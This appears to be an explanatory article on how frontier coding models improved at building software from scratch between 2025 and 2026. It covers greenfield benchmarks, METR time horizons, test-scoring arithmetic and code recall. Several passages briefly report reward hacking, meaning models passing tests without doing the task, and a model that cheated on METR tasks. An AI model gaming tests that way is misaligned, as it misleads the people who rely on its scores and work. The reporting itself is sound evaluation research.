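# How frontier coding models improved at building new software, from 2025 to early 2026

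## Greenfield tasks, coding agents and the models of the period

Large language models are neural networks trained on large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. In the early 2020s, programmers began using them to complete the line or function they were typing. By the start of 2025, frontier models, the most capable general models available at a given date, could also use a bug report to find and fix the bug in an existing project. Over the following year, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese developers progressed to building whole programs from a written description.

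Programmers call a job of that kind a greenfield task, after land nobody has built on. It starts from an empty workspace, with no existing code to fit into. An existing-code task, often called "brownfield" work, changes or extends a codebase.

### What the builder has to decide

Someone fixing a bug works in a project where the language, file structure, function names and arguments, and outside libraries have already been chosen. The fix may take only ten lines, and the hard part is finding where to put them without breaking something that worked before (a regression). SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, was long the standard test of this skill.

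In a greenfield task, those decisions have not yet been made. To build a small tool that keeps a reading list and publishes it as a web page, the builder has to pick a language, choose between a text file and a database, decide what a "book" record contains and how the storage code passes it to the page-writing code, choose which libraries to rely on, and write the steps that install the tool on another machine. Early choices constrain later ones. For example, if the record has no field for a second author, the builder may not notice until the export, search and import code all depend on that format.

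How much a greenfield task leaves open depends on the specification, the written statement of what the software must do. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, leaves relatively little open. Its typical specification is about 17,000 characters long and defines every behaviour that the grading will check. The container in which the agent works already holds the libraries it needs. The agent decides the internal structure, the helper functions and the layout of the files. The median project behind these tasks has 46 code files and about 7,400 lines. A one-page description of a web application leaves far more to the builder, including much of what the users will see.

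Such work is hard to grade because two correct programs may share no code. Benchmarks usually rely on hidden tests, which are automatic checks that the agent cannot see while it works and that check only what the finished program does. Some benchmarks also supply a reference program, an existing program whose behaviour defines the right answer, and let the agent run and study it. Both kinds of task are often based on public open-source projects, which creates a risk of contamination, meaning that the answer may have been in the model's training data.

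### One pass through the loop

A language model on its own only produces text. A coding agent is a model that works in a loop, using tools to edit files, run commands and read the results. The scaffold is the software around the model that runs this loop and supplies the tools, instructions and memory.

At the start of a greenfield task, the scaffold sends the model its standing instructions, a list of the tools it may call and the specification. The model writes out some reasoning and then a tool call, such as a command that lists the workspace and the installed compilers. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the session record and sends the record back. The model then drafts a plan, creates the first files and runs the program. When it gets an error message, it edits a file and runs the program again. It cannot see the hidden tests, so it has to write its own from the specification.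 If it misreads a requirement, it can write wrong code and a wrong test that the code passes.

In the plain scaffold that Ding and colleagues used, the agent ends its run by calling a "submit" tool when it judges the work complete. Nothing in the workspace can confirm that judgement. The scaffold also limits each run to four hours, 1,000 turns of the loop and a million tokens of context (a token is a word or part of one). No run reached the turn or token limit. The average run took between 56 and 220 turns, depending on the model.

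The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and a long build can fill it with old file listings and error messages. The common remedy is compaction, in which the model summarizes the session so far and continues from the summary, but this loses details. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model from the second half of 2026, each compaction can drop the reason an earlier fix failed. The announcement presents running notes and a searchable archive of earlier windows as a replacement. In 2025, developers mostly had summaries, or files in which the agent kept notes.

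Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model writes to itself before it acts, matters a good deal for greenfield work. When Ding and colleagues raised it step by step for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both models used more tokens and completed more tasks at each step, up to a setting labelled "xhigh". At the maximum setting, Opus 4.8 used many more tokens than at "xhigh" but did no better. For 11 of the 13 models they tested, the longest stretch of reasoning typically fell within the first dozen turns, which makes sense when a model has the whole specification from the start and no old code to explore.

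The scaffold can also affect a score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, changed its testing software in early 2026 and ran five models on the same tasks under the old and new systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the old one, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). A coding score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, so comparing models tested with different scaffolds is risky.

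### Training against automatic checks

Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training that follows the initial training on text. The model attempts a programming task many times in a sealed environment, and a test suite checks each attempt. Attempts that pass earn a reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in those attempts more likely. No person has to read the code, so developers can repeat the process over a very large number of tasks.

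*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, credits this method with the gains in coding and mathematics, because software can check answers in both fields. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to become clear. This limit also applies within programming, because a test suite rewards only what it measures. Code that is hard to read or insecure earns full reward if no test covers those faults. Models also find ways to pass tests without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking and has become a practical problem in evaluating them.

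### The releases

The table lists the main releases for coding from February 2025 to February 2026. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, came mostly from Chinese developers.

| Month | Model | Developer | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | Optional extended reasoning; launched with a preview of the coding agent Claude Code |
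| Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Built-in reasoning with a context window of a million tokens |
| Apr 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | Could call tools in the middle of its reasoning |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | Aimed at long agent sessions; Claude Code left preview |
| Jul 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI (open-weight) | Very large open model built for tool use |
| Jul 2025 | Qwen3-Coder | Alibaba (open-weight) | Specialised coding model with its own command-line agent |
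| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | Brought fast answers and long reasoning into one product line |
| Aug 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | Incremental update to Opus 4 |
| Sep 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Stronger long-running coding at the mid-range price |
| Sep 2025 | GLM-4.6 | Z.ai (open-weight) | Longer context and better agent work than GLM-4.5 |
| Nov 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI (open-weight) | Alternated reasoning with long chains of tool calls |
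| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | New model generation |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | Trained to continue across several context windows by compaction |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Longest time horizon METR had measured at that date |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | General upgrade to the GPT-5 line |
| Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek (open-weight) | Cheaper processing of long contexts; reasoning during tool use |
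| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Million-token context in beta; teams of agents in Claude Code |
| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | Joined the specialised coding line to GPT-5.2's general abilities |
| Feb 2026 | GLM-5 | Z.ai (open-weight) | Larger model aimed at long engineering tasks |
| Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Stronger reasoning than Gemini 3 Pro |

*The Autonomous Frontier* dates the releases of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 to the same month, nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Results from "late 2025" can therefore come from quite different models, depending on the week.

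All of these models are old by December 2026 standards. The strongest public ones are now Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Anthropic and OpenAI models top the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, though neither met Epoch's standard for its own employees on tasks from Epoch's own work. A model can lead overall without leading in software. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) put the earlier GPT-6 Astra at the top of the general index but behind Claude Fable 5.1 on the software part, where it scored 164 to Fable's 167.

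### METR's time horizon

Benchmarks become less useful as models learn to pass them, and scores on an old benchmark are not comparable with scores on its replacement. To get around this, METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt its tasks. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so that times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where METR has no reliable timing it uses an expert's estimate or a time from quality checks. A model then makes six independent runs at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

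p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The 80% horizon is always shorter, because p reaches 0.8 where (t/h)^β equals a quarter. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

METR calculates error ranges by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and runs, refitting the curve to each sample, and recording how much the result varies.

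| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | January 2026 estimate |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | January 2026 estimate |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | January 2026 estimate |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | January 2026 estimate |
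| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | about 12 h | 5 h 18 min to 66 h | After March 2026 correction |

The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. It is not strictly comparable with the other rows. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of early models by less (METR, 2026). With this correction, the horizon for Opus 4.5 would be somewhat lower.

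The point estimates imply that the horizon grew about twelvefold in a year. The growth is threefold if measured from the top of the range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6, and more than a hundredfold if measured from the bottom of the first range to the top of the second. The uncertainty in the growth is smaller than that spread suggests, because both horizons were estimated from the same tasks and an error in a task's human time shifts both. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human times and found this pattern. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

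Much of the interval's width comes from a shortage of long tasks. METR's suite in early 2026 had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. Cotra, who does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, reports that of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

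METR (2026) describes a model's time horizon as the amount of human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate. METR cautions that a 12-hour horizon does not mean an agent can work alone for 12 hours, and models usually finish much faster than people do. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The human in the comparison is someone like a new hire or a freelancer, who lacks the background of a regular team member. The tasks have clear goals that software can score, and METR found that success drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

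The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis, estimates from the data how the time a task takes a human relates to its difficulty for a model. Difficulty barely rises between about two and thirty minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. That flat stretch may explain some of the fast early progress on METR's chart.

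By May 2026, models had reached the limit of what METR's task suite could measure, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it declined to give a firm figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the figure at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are excluded, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

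METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and added much longer tasks to the suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra now finishes tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Because the suite changed, the working-week figure is not directly comparable with Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Most of the human times in the new suite are also estimates.

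Whether any of this carries over to ordinary work is disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Cotra, by contrast, thought that agents already had a horizon of more than a hundred hours in March 2026 on certain extremely well-specified builds, such as a C compiler. These findings can both be right, because the horizon seems to depend heavily on how much of the thinking someone has already put into the specification. Internal work at a company is messy, whereas a compiler has a long written standard and decades of tests.

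### Why 99% of the tests can mean almost no finished programs

Test pass rate and full resolution are two ways of scoring a finished program, and they give very different numbers. The test pass rate is the share of tests that a program passes. Full resolution means passing every test for a task, and pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model fully resolves in a single attempt.

If a model has a 99% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, its chance of passing all n tests is 0.99ⁿ. The table covers the median task in E2E-SWE, which has 38 hidden tests, as well as suites at that benchmark's 10th and 90th percentiles for size and a suite of 770 tests.

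| Tests per task | Expected failures | Test pass rate | Chance of full resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.2 | 99% | 81% |
| 38 | 0.4 | 99% | 68% |
| 96 | 1.0 | 99% | 38% |
| 770 | 7.7 | 99% | 0.04% |

Code quality is the same in every row. To have a 68% chance of passing all 770 tests, the model would need to pass each one about 99.95% of the time.

Real failures are not independent, so the table is not a forecast. A broken installation script makes every test fail at once, and an agent that misreads one rule about dates fails all six tests that involve dates. This clustering can make full resolution far more common than the table indicates. If one program in a hundred fails to install and the other ninety-nine are perfect, the average test pass rate and the full resolution rate are both 99%. But if every program fails the same eight obscure tests out of 770, the pass rate is still about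 99% and the full resolution rate is zero.

Ding and colleagues give no partial credit, on the grounds that one missing behaviour can make a program useless and that a fractional score partly reflects how finely someone divided the checks. This rule makes the results depend heavily on the quality of the tests. A correct program fails if even one test requires something the specification never mentioned, and in a suite of hundreds, any test could have this fault.

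## Building a library from a detailed specification: NL2Repo-Bench and E2E-SWE

A library is a package of code that other programs call, such as a reader for configuration files or a toolkit for web requests. Libraries suit greenfield benchmarks because they have no visual interface to judge, and established ones come with large test suites. In December 2025, ByteDance and partners including Peking University released *NL2Repo-Bench* (Jingzhe Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 104 Python libraries. For each one, an agent starts with a single document and an empty workspace, and must build an installable library that passes the real project's tests.

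In October 2026, Ding and colleagues at Meta (a different Ding) published E2E-SWE, a benchmark with a very similar task. The best model fully resolved 68% of the tasks in E2E-SWE but only 22% of those in NL2Repo-Bench, even though NL2Repo-Bench's libraries are mostly smaller. A low score can therefore reflect the specification and the tests as well as the model.

### What the agent receives in NL2Repo-Bench

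The ByteDance team took its libraries from GitHub. Each had between 300 and 120,000 lines of code, at least ten stars from users, some activity in the past three years, and a test suite that the official version passed. System tools and data-processing libraries were the largest groups.

Annotators then wrote a document for each project based on its code. A program scanned the project and listed its classes, functions and arguments, and the annotators described what each one does, what it takes in and what it returns. They added an overview, the outside packages the project needs, its directory layout and some usage examples. The documents average about 18,800 tokens.

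With such a document, many design decisions are already made. *Repo0* (2026), which presents a method for generating whole projects, notes that it includes the original project's architecture and module layout. The agent still has to write every module, make the modules work together and package the result so that it installs. It also has to correctly implement any behaviour that the tests check but the document describes only loosely.

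The team graded each library by running the original project's tests on it in a prepared container. The main score is the average test pass rate. The grading was slightly more lenient than the original projects would be, because the team ran every test it could even when some test files crashed on loading, and dropped build checks unrelated to function, such as a README requirement. Agents had no limit on turns.

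### The scores of December 2025

The table shows the test pass rate by size of the original project, the pass rate across all projects, and the number of libraries fully resolved.

| Model | Up to 1,500 lines | 1,500 to 4,000 lines | Over 4,000 lines | All projects | Fully resolved, of 104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (in Claude Code) | 51.8% | 44.5% | 25.1% | 40.2% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.1% | 41.3% | 16.1% | 37.0% | 5 |
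| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.9% | 40.9% | 16.8% | 34.2% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.1% | 29.1% | 12.9% | 27.6% | 1 |
| Kimi K2 | 40.8% | 20.2% | 11.6% | 22.7% | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 38.4% | 20.7% | 9.6% | 21.7% | 1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 34.4% | 15.5% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25.0% | 11.3% | 6.5% | 13.8% | 1 |

No model passed half of the tests, and none fully resolved more than five libraries. Claude Sonnet 4 resolved five and the higher-scoring Sonnet 4.5 only three, but a difference of two libraries in one run means little.

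Most of the models ran in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold. Gemini 3 Pro kept getting stuck in loops there, so the team ran it in Cursor's command-line agent instead. The team tried Sonnet 4.5 in three scaffolds, and it scored between 39.2% and 40.2% in all of them. The scaffold seems to have mattered little for that model on this benchmark, though it matters more on some similar benchmarks.

Every model did worse on larger projects, and Sonnet 4.5's pass rate on the largest was half its rate on the smallest. Models still did worse on larger projects in late 2026. *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026) tested 13 newer models on builds from scratch. Their mean score, on a scale from zero to one, fell from 0.393 on projects of about six modules to 0.038 on projects of about 119. The scale differs from ByteDance's, so only the direction of the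 trend is comparable.

### Stopping early, waiting and broken imports

GPT-5 did worse on this benchmark than on other coding tests. It averaged 78 turns per library, against 182 for Sonnet 4.5, and on 84.5% of the tasks it never called the tool that ends a run. In *NL2Repo-Bench*, that category includes both runs in which the agent stopped to wait for a user and runs that ran out of time. The case studies suggest that GPT-5 was waiting. It would set up the structure of a project and ask whether to go on, with no user there to answer. The benchmark then tested whatever files existed.

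GPT-5's 21.7% therefore partly reflects how often it stopped to ask for input when no user was there to answer. It might have scored much higher if the scaffold had answered each question with an instruction to continue, though the team did not report trying this. GPT-5 passed about as many tests in 78 turns as DeepSeek-V3.1 did in 202 and Kimi K2 did in 275, which suggests that it lost more points by stopping than by writing bad code.

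GPT-5 itself ended another 13.4% of its runs before turn 100, which the team counts as stopping too early. That threshold is doubtful, because when Meta later ran newer models on the same libraries, GPT-5.5 averaged 34 turns and fully resolved 13 libraries, more than twice as many as any model did in 2025.

Overconfidence does seem to have hurt Qwen3-235B Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. It declared itself finished before turn 100 on 49% of tasks and never finished on another 46%. The ByteDance team suspects that the model concluded by reasoning that its code was correct instead of running it. Claude Sonnet 4 never stopped early by this definition, and it failed to finish on only 1.9% of tasks.

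Agents also used their tools in different orders. Sonnet 4.5 tended to edit a file, run the tests and edit again. Some weaker models made many edits in a row without running anything, so errors accumulated and became hard to trace. Others listed directories and opened files for long stretches without changing them. Models that made more use of the planning tool tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.71. However, the comparison covers only nine models, and GPT-5 used a larger share of its calls for planning than any other model.

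Many of the finished libraries failed for structural reasons. Python treats a folder as an ordinary package only if it contains a file called `__init__.py`, and agents sometimes left that file out. In other cases, one module imported something that another module did not define. One such mistake can cause every test that loads the package to fail, even if the rest of the code is good. Agents also gave functions different arguments or attributes from those the tests used.

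Two further experiments help explain what limited the scores. In the first, the team capped the number of turns Sonnet 4.5 could take. Its score rose as the cap increased from 50 to 200 turns but barely changed above that, so longer runs would not have raised it much further.

In the second experiment, the team put the tests in the workspace where Sonnet 4.5 could see them. Its test pass rate rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, and the number of libraries it fully resolved rose from 3 to 18. Nine of the 18 were among the 26 smallest projects, and only two were among the 32 largest. The visible tests could have helped by supplying requirements that the document left out, by showing the agent which parts of its code were wrong, or both. The experiment does not separate these effects. But Sonnet 4.5 still failed at least one test on 86 of the 104 libraries when it could see every requirement, so vague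 documents cannot have been its only problem.

### Writing the tests first

A real project's tests often call private helper functions that a different, equally correct program would not have. For each of the 186 tasks in E2E-SWE, the Meta team therefore had an engineer work with a language model to write a new test suite that uses only the public interface and checks only what a user could observe. The tasks cover 11 programming languages, and 55% are in Python.

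The engineer then wrote the specification to match the tests. Every behaviour a test checks must appear in the specification or follow from a standard convention, and every behaviour in the specification must have a test. For example, if a test requires an empty input file to produce an empty list but the specification doesn't mention empty files, the engineer either adds that rule to the specification or loosens the test to accept any reasonable result.

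Language models then audited each task in three ways:

- One reviewer compared the tests with the original project, without seeing the specification, to check that they covered the main functions.
- Another compared the specification with the tests, without seeing the original project, and looked for tests that demanded something unstated.
- A third examined tests that real agents had failed, and decided whether the agent had broken a stated rule or the task was at fault.

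A repair agent fixed the faults the audits found, and the cycle repeated. The third kind of audit catches problems that are hard to notice by reading the specification, because an agent that interprets it differently from its author produces a concrete example of the ambiguity. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark of 165 applications, uses the same technique to repair its specifications.

The agent has no network access during a run, so it cannot download the original project. To grade the result, the benchmark copies the code into a fresh container and runs the agent's own installation script before the hidden tests. A program fails if it depends on something left over on the agent's machine.

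### From 23% to 68% on the same tasks

Ding and colleagues ran each of 13 models four times, using the same plain scaffold. The table gives the models' full resolution rates and each model's result from a single run on NL2Repo-Bench. The last column gives the number of E2E-SWE tasks on which more than half of a model's code matched the original project.

| Model | Reasoning effort | E2E-SWE | NL2Repo-Bench | Tasks with over half the code matching |
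|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | xhigh | 67.7% | 22.1% | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | high | 65.3% | 19.2% | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | max | 61.2% | 7.7% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | xhigh | 51.9% | 13.5% | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | max | 51.8% | 8.7% | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | xhigh | 46.1% | 12.5% | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | max | 45.2% | 9.6% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | xhigh | 43.1% | 13.5% | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | high | 42.3% | 14.4% | 4 |
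| Gemini 3.8 Flash | high | 36.7% | 8.7% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | high | 22.6% | 8.7% | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | high | 22.2% | 9.6% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | high | 11.7% | 8.7% | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is the only frontier model of early 2026 on the list. It fully resolved 22.6% of the tasks, while Opus 5, released later that year, resolved 67.7%. The tasks and scaffold were the same, but Opus 4.6 ran at "high" effort and Opus 5 at "xhigh". Higher effort generally raises scores, so the setting could explain part of the gap, though probably only a small part, since Claude Fable 5 reached 65.3% at "high".

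Newer models also planned earlier. Fable 5 usually did its longest stretch of reasoning on its second turn, before it had written much code. That stretch was typically 63,000 tokens long and on average made up about half of all the reasoning in the run. Opus 4.6's longest stretch typically came around turn 68 and was only about 2,100 tokens long. Opus 4.6 averaged 220 turns per task, compared with 56 for Fable 5.

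Having the whole specification at the start cannot fully explain the early peak, because Opus 4.6 had it too and spread its reasoning thinly across turns. A good result also doesn't require an enormous plan. GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 61.2%, although it peaked at about 7,300 tokens on its third turn and used roughly half as many output tokens as Fable 5 over the whole run.

To find out how many failures came from faulty tasks, the Meta team had Claude Opus 5 examine the failed tests from 744 attempts by four models. In 29 attempts, it attributed at least one failed test to a fault in the task. Ignoring those tests would have turned 16 attempts from failures into successes, which is 2.2% of all attempts and about 4% of the failed ones. Opus 5 was itself one of the four models, and it can both miss real faults and report faults that don't exist. But even if it missed two faults for every one it found,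 the models would still be responsible for most of the failures.

### Are NL2Repo-Bench's scores too low?

On NL2Repo-Bench, 11 of the 13 models fully resolved between 8 and 15 of the 104 libraries, or roughly 10%. Opus 5 resolved 23 and Fable 5 resolved 20. These results are not directly comparable with those from December 2025 because Meta used its own scaffold, cut off the network and installed the required packages in advance, which removes one source of failure.

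Ding and colleagues suggest that unclear requirements and overly strict tests make many NL2Repo-Bench tasks effectively unsolvable. They point out that every model scored lower on NL2Repo-Bench than on E2E-SWE, even though models wrote fewer tokens per run on NL2Repo-Bench and its typical project has between 1,500 and 4,000 lines, against about 7,400 in E2E-SWE.

The order of the models is better evidence that difficulty alone doesn't explain the NL2Repo-Bench results. GPT-5.6 Sol resolved more than five times as many E2E-SWE tasks as Gemini 3.6 Flash, but it came last on NL2Repo-Bench, one library behind. If difficulty were the only obstacle, the stronger model should still have resolved more libraries. The near-tie makes more sense if almost any recent model can build a small group of libraries with clear documents and fair tests, while something other than skill blocks the rest.

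Caution is warranted because the Meta team audited failed tests on its own benchmark but not on NL2Repo-Bench, and it has an interest in showing that its benchmark is better. A project's own test suite can also be much longer than the 38 tests of a typical E2E-SWE task, and a longer suite lowers full resolution even when every test is fair. The ByteDance team had also used a program to confirm that each document covered every function, and a senior engineer had reviewed the failures in early test runs and corrected the documents.

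Those checks could miss faults in the documents. A program can confirm that a document names a function and lists its arguments, but not that it explains what happens when the input is malformed. The engineer was reading the failures of 2025 models, which made so many mistakes of their own that faults in the documents would have been hard to spot.

*CodeTeam* (Wang et al., 2026) tested several ways of organising agents on the same benchmark. None of the methods fully resolved a single library in 520 attempts. This result fits both explanations. At least 23 of the libraries can be built from the document, because Opus 5 built them, but the maximum number is unknown. Repeating ByteDance's experiment with visible tests would help to find it. If Opus 5 passed nearly all the tests when it could see them, the missing requirements would explain its earlier failures.

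Meta's explanation is probably right for the models of late 2026, but much less so for those of 2025. A model that fails 60% of the individual tests and produces packages that do not load has problems that no specification could fix. As models stop making such mistakes, faults in the benchmark account for a growing share of the remaining failures. OpenAI found similar faults when it audited SWE-bench Verified.

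### Taking requirements away

NL2Repo-Bench and E2E-SWE differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of the specification. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolates it by keeping the tasks and tests fixed and varying only what the agent knows. Its 100 tasks come from jobs on the freelance site Upwork that each paid the freelancer at least $4,000. In the first condition, the agent gets only an incomplete request. In the second, it gets the same request but can first question a simulated client, a language model that knows the full requirements, while another model checks the client's replies. In the third, it gets the complete requirements at the start.

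| Model | Incomplete request only | After questioning the client | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The figures are full resolution rates. Li and colleagues tested nine models with a simulated client, and GPT-6 Astra was the strongest at 67%, while GLM-5.3 Flash was the weakest. GLM-5.3 Flash did at least as well with complete requirements as GPT-6 Astra did when it had to ask the client for them, so on these tasks a better specification made as much difference as the gap in skill between the strongest and weakest models.

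The lowest figures understate how useful the programs were. Some of the missing requirements covered how to start the program and the format of its input and output. A program built on a wrong guess about these fails every test, even if a client could have corrected the mistake in five minutes. The tasks also include starter files, so they are not strictly greenfield.

Asking questions recovered only part of the missing information, because some details never came up and the agents misunderstood others. When Li and colleagues quizzed the agents about requirements that the client had fully explained, between 2.8% and 6.4% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model. Even with complete requirements, both models failed at least a quarter of the tasks, so implementation was also a problem.

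### Remembering the original code

Every project used in E2E-SWE and NL2Repo-Bench is public, so contamination is a risk for both. Names alone can be enough for an agent to recognise a library, which it might then write from memory instead of building from the specification.

Ding and colleagues measured this by cutting the agent's code and the original code into overlapping stretches of 12 tokens and counting how many of the agent's stretches also occur in the original:

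containment = |G₁₂ ∩ R₁₂| / |G₁₂|

G₁₂ is the collection of 12-token stretches in the generated code, and R₁₂ is the collection in the reference code. A value of 0.5 means half of the stretches in the generated code also appear in the reference code. Short matches happen by chance, since many Python files open with similar import lines, but two independently written programs should not share half of their code.

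Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each passed that level on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks and produced at least one program about 98% identical to the original by this measure. Kimi K3 passed it on four tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 on two. The other eight models never did; among them, Opus 4.6's highest similarity was 33% and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 14%. Only some models therefore recall code on this scale, and Sol's results show that a model can do well without it.

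The heavy overlap had little effect on the scores. Opus 5 resolved tasks with more than 50% overlap at a rate 9.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The difference was 5.3 points for Opus 4.8 and slightly negative for Fable 5. Leaving those tasks out would lower Opus 5's score by only about one point. This may be because the tests and specifications are new, so remembered code may not match them exactly, and even one mismatch leaves a task unresolved. But Opus 5 had only 25 high-overlap tasks, so the uncertainty on its 9.6-point difference is at least ten points either way, and it could still have a real advantage on those tasks.

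Recall may have mattered more on NL2Repo-Bench than on E2E-SWE. If a document leaves out a behaviour that the original tests check, a model that has memorised the original library can fill the gap. The five models with any high-overlap tasks in E2E-SWE also resolved the most NL2Repo-Bench libraries. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 both beat GPT-5.6 Sol on NL2Repo-Bench, although Sol was far ahead of them on E2E-SWE. Recall would help explain why the order of the models changes so much between the benchmarks, but this is only a pattern across 13 single runs, and GPT-5.5 was just one library behind Sonnet 5.

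Measuring overlap also misses a good deal of recall, because a model can remember how a program works and write it in new words. *ReproBAIT* (2026), which asked agents to rebuild AI tools for biology, looked for exact matches of at least 25 tokens and also had a language model check the transcripts for signs of memory. For one of the three tools, the language model flagged 17 of 24 runs as showing clear or possible recall, yet the highest average overlap for any combination of model and instructions was 6.3%. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026) gives a related warning about agents that can see a project's source code while rewriting it.

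### Building in a language with little public code

*SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits recall in a different way, by using MoonBit, a young programming language with few public projects. Its 22 tasks involve writing programs such as a reader for the YAML configuration format, an HTML parser and a solver for logic problems, and most of these programs had no MoonBit version to copy. The specifications are the published standards for each format or language.

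GPT-5.3-Codex solved 19 of the 22 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex 17, Claude Opus 4.6 15 and Claude Opus 4.5 10. All four models solved all six easy tasks. Of the eight hardest, GPT-5.3-Codex solved five, GPT-5.2-Codex and Opus 4.6 four each, and Opus 4.5 one. Frontier models of late 2025 and early 2026 could thus build substantial programs without any matching code to reproduce.

These scores are much higher than the 22.6% that Opus 4.6 reached on E2E-SWE, but Zhang and colleagues gave their agents more help. The agents started with the function names and types, could see a tenth of the tests, and could submit their work, learn whether it had passed and try again. The standards are also unusually complete specifications. Writing in MoonBit prevents agents from copying existing code, but good HTML parsers exist in many other languages, and a model that has memorized how one of them works can reuse its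 design.

A new language such as MoonBit also makes the work harder for reasons unrelated to whether a model remembers a particular program. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the top model in ByteDance's 2025 table, solved none of the six easy tasks, although it passed an average of 76% of the tests per task. It may have had as much trouble with MoonBit as with the programs themselves.

Results on the hard tasks varied widely. GPT-5.2-Codex worked on a parser for JavaScript for 42 hours, wrote more than 33,000 lines and passed 604 of 618 tests. Opus 4.6 wrote about 17,000 lines for a Python parser and passed none of 653 tests, while the older Opus 4.5 passed 397 with less code. On the hard tasks, between 41% and 65% of the agents' recorded actions were spent reading existing code. After a few thousand lines, an agent that started from scratch is maintaining its own codebase.

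### Failing by one or two tests

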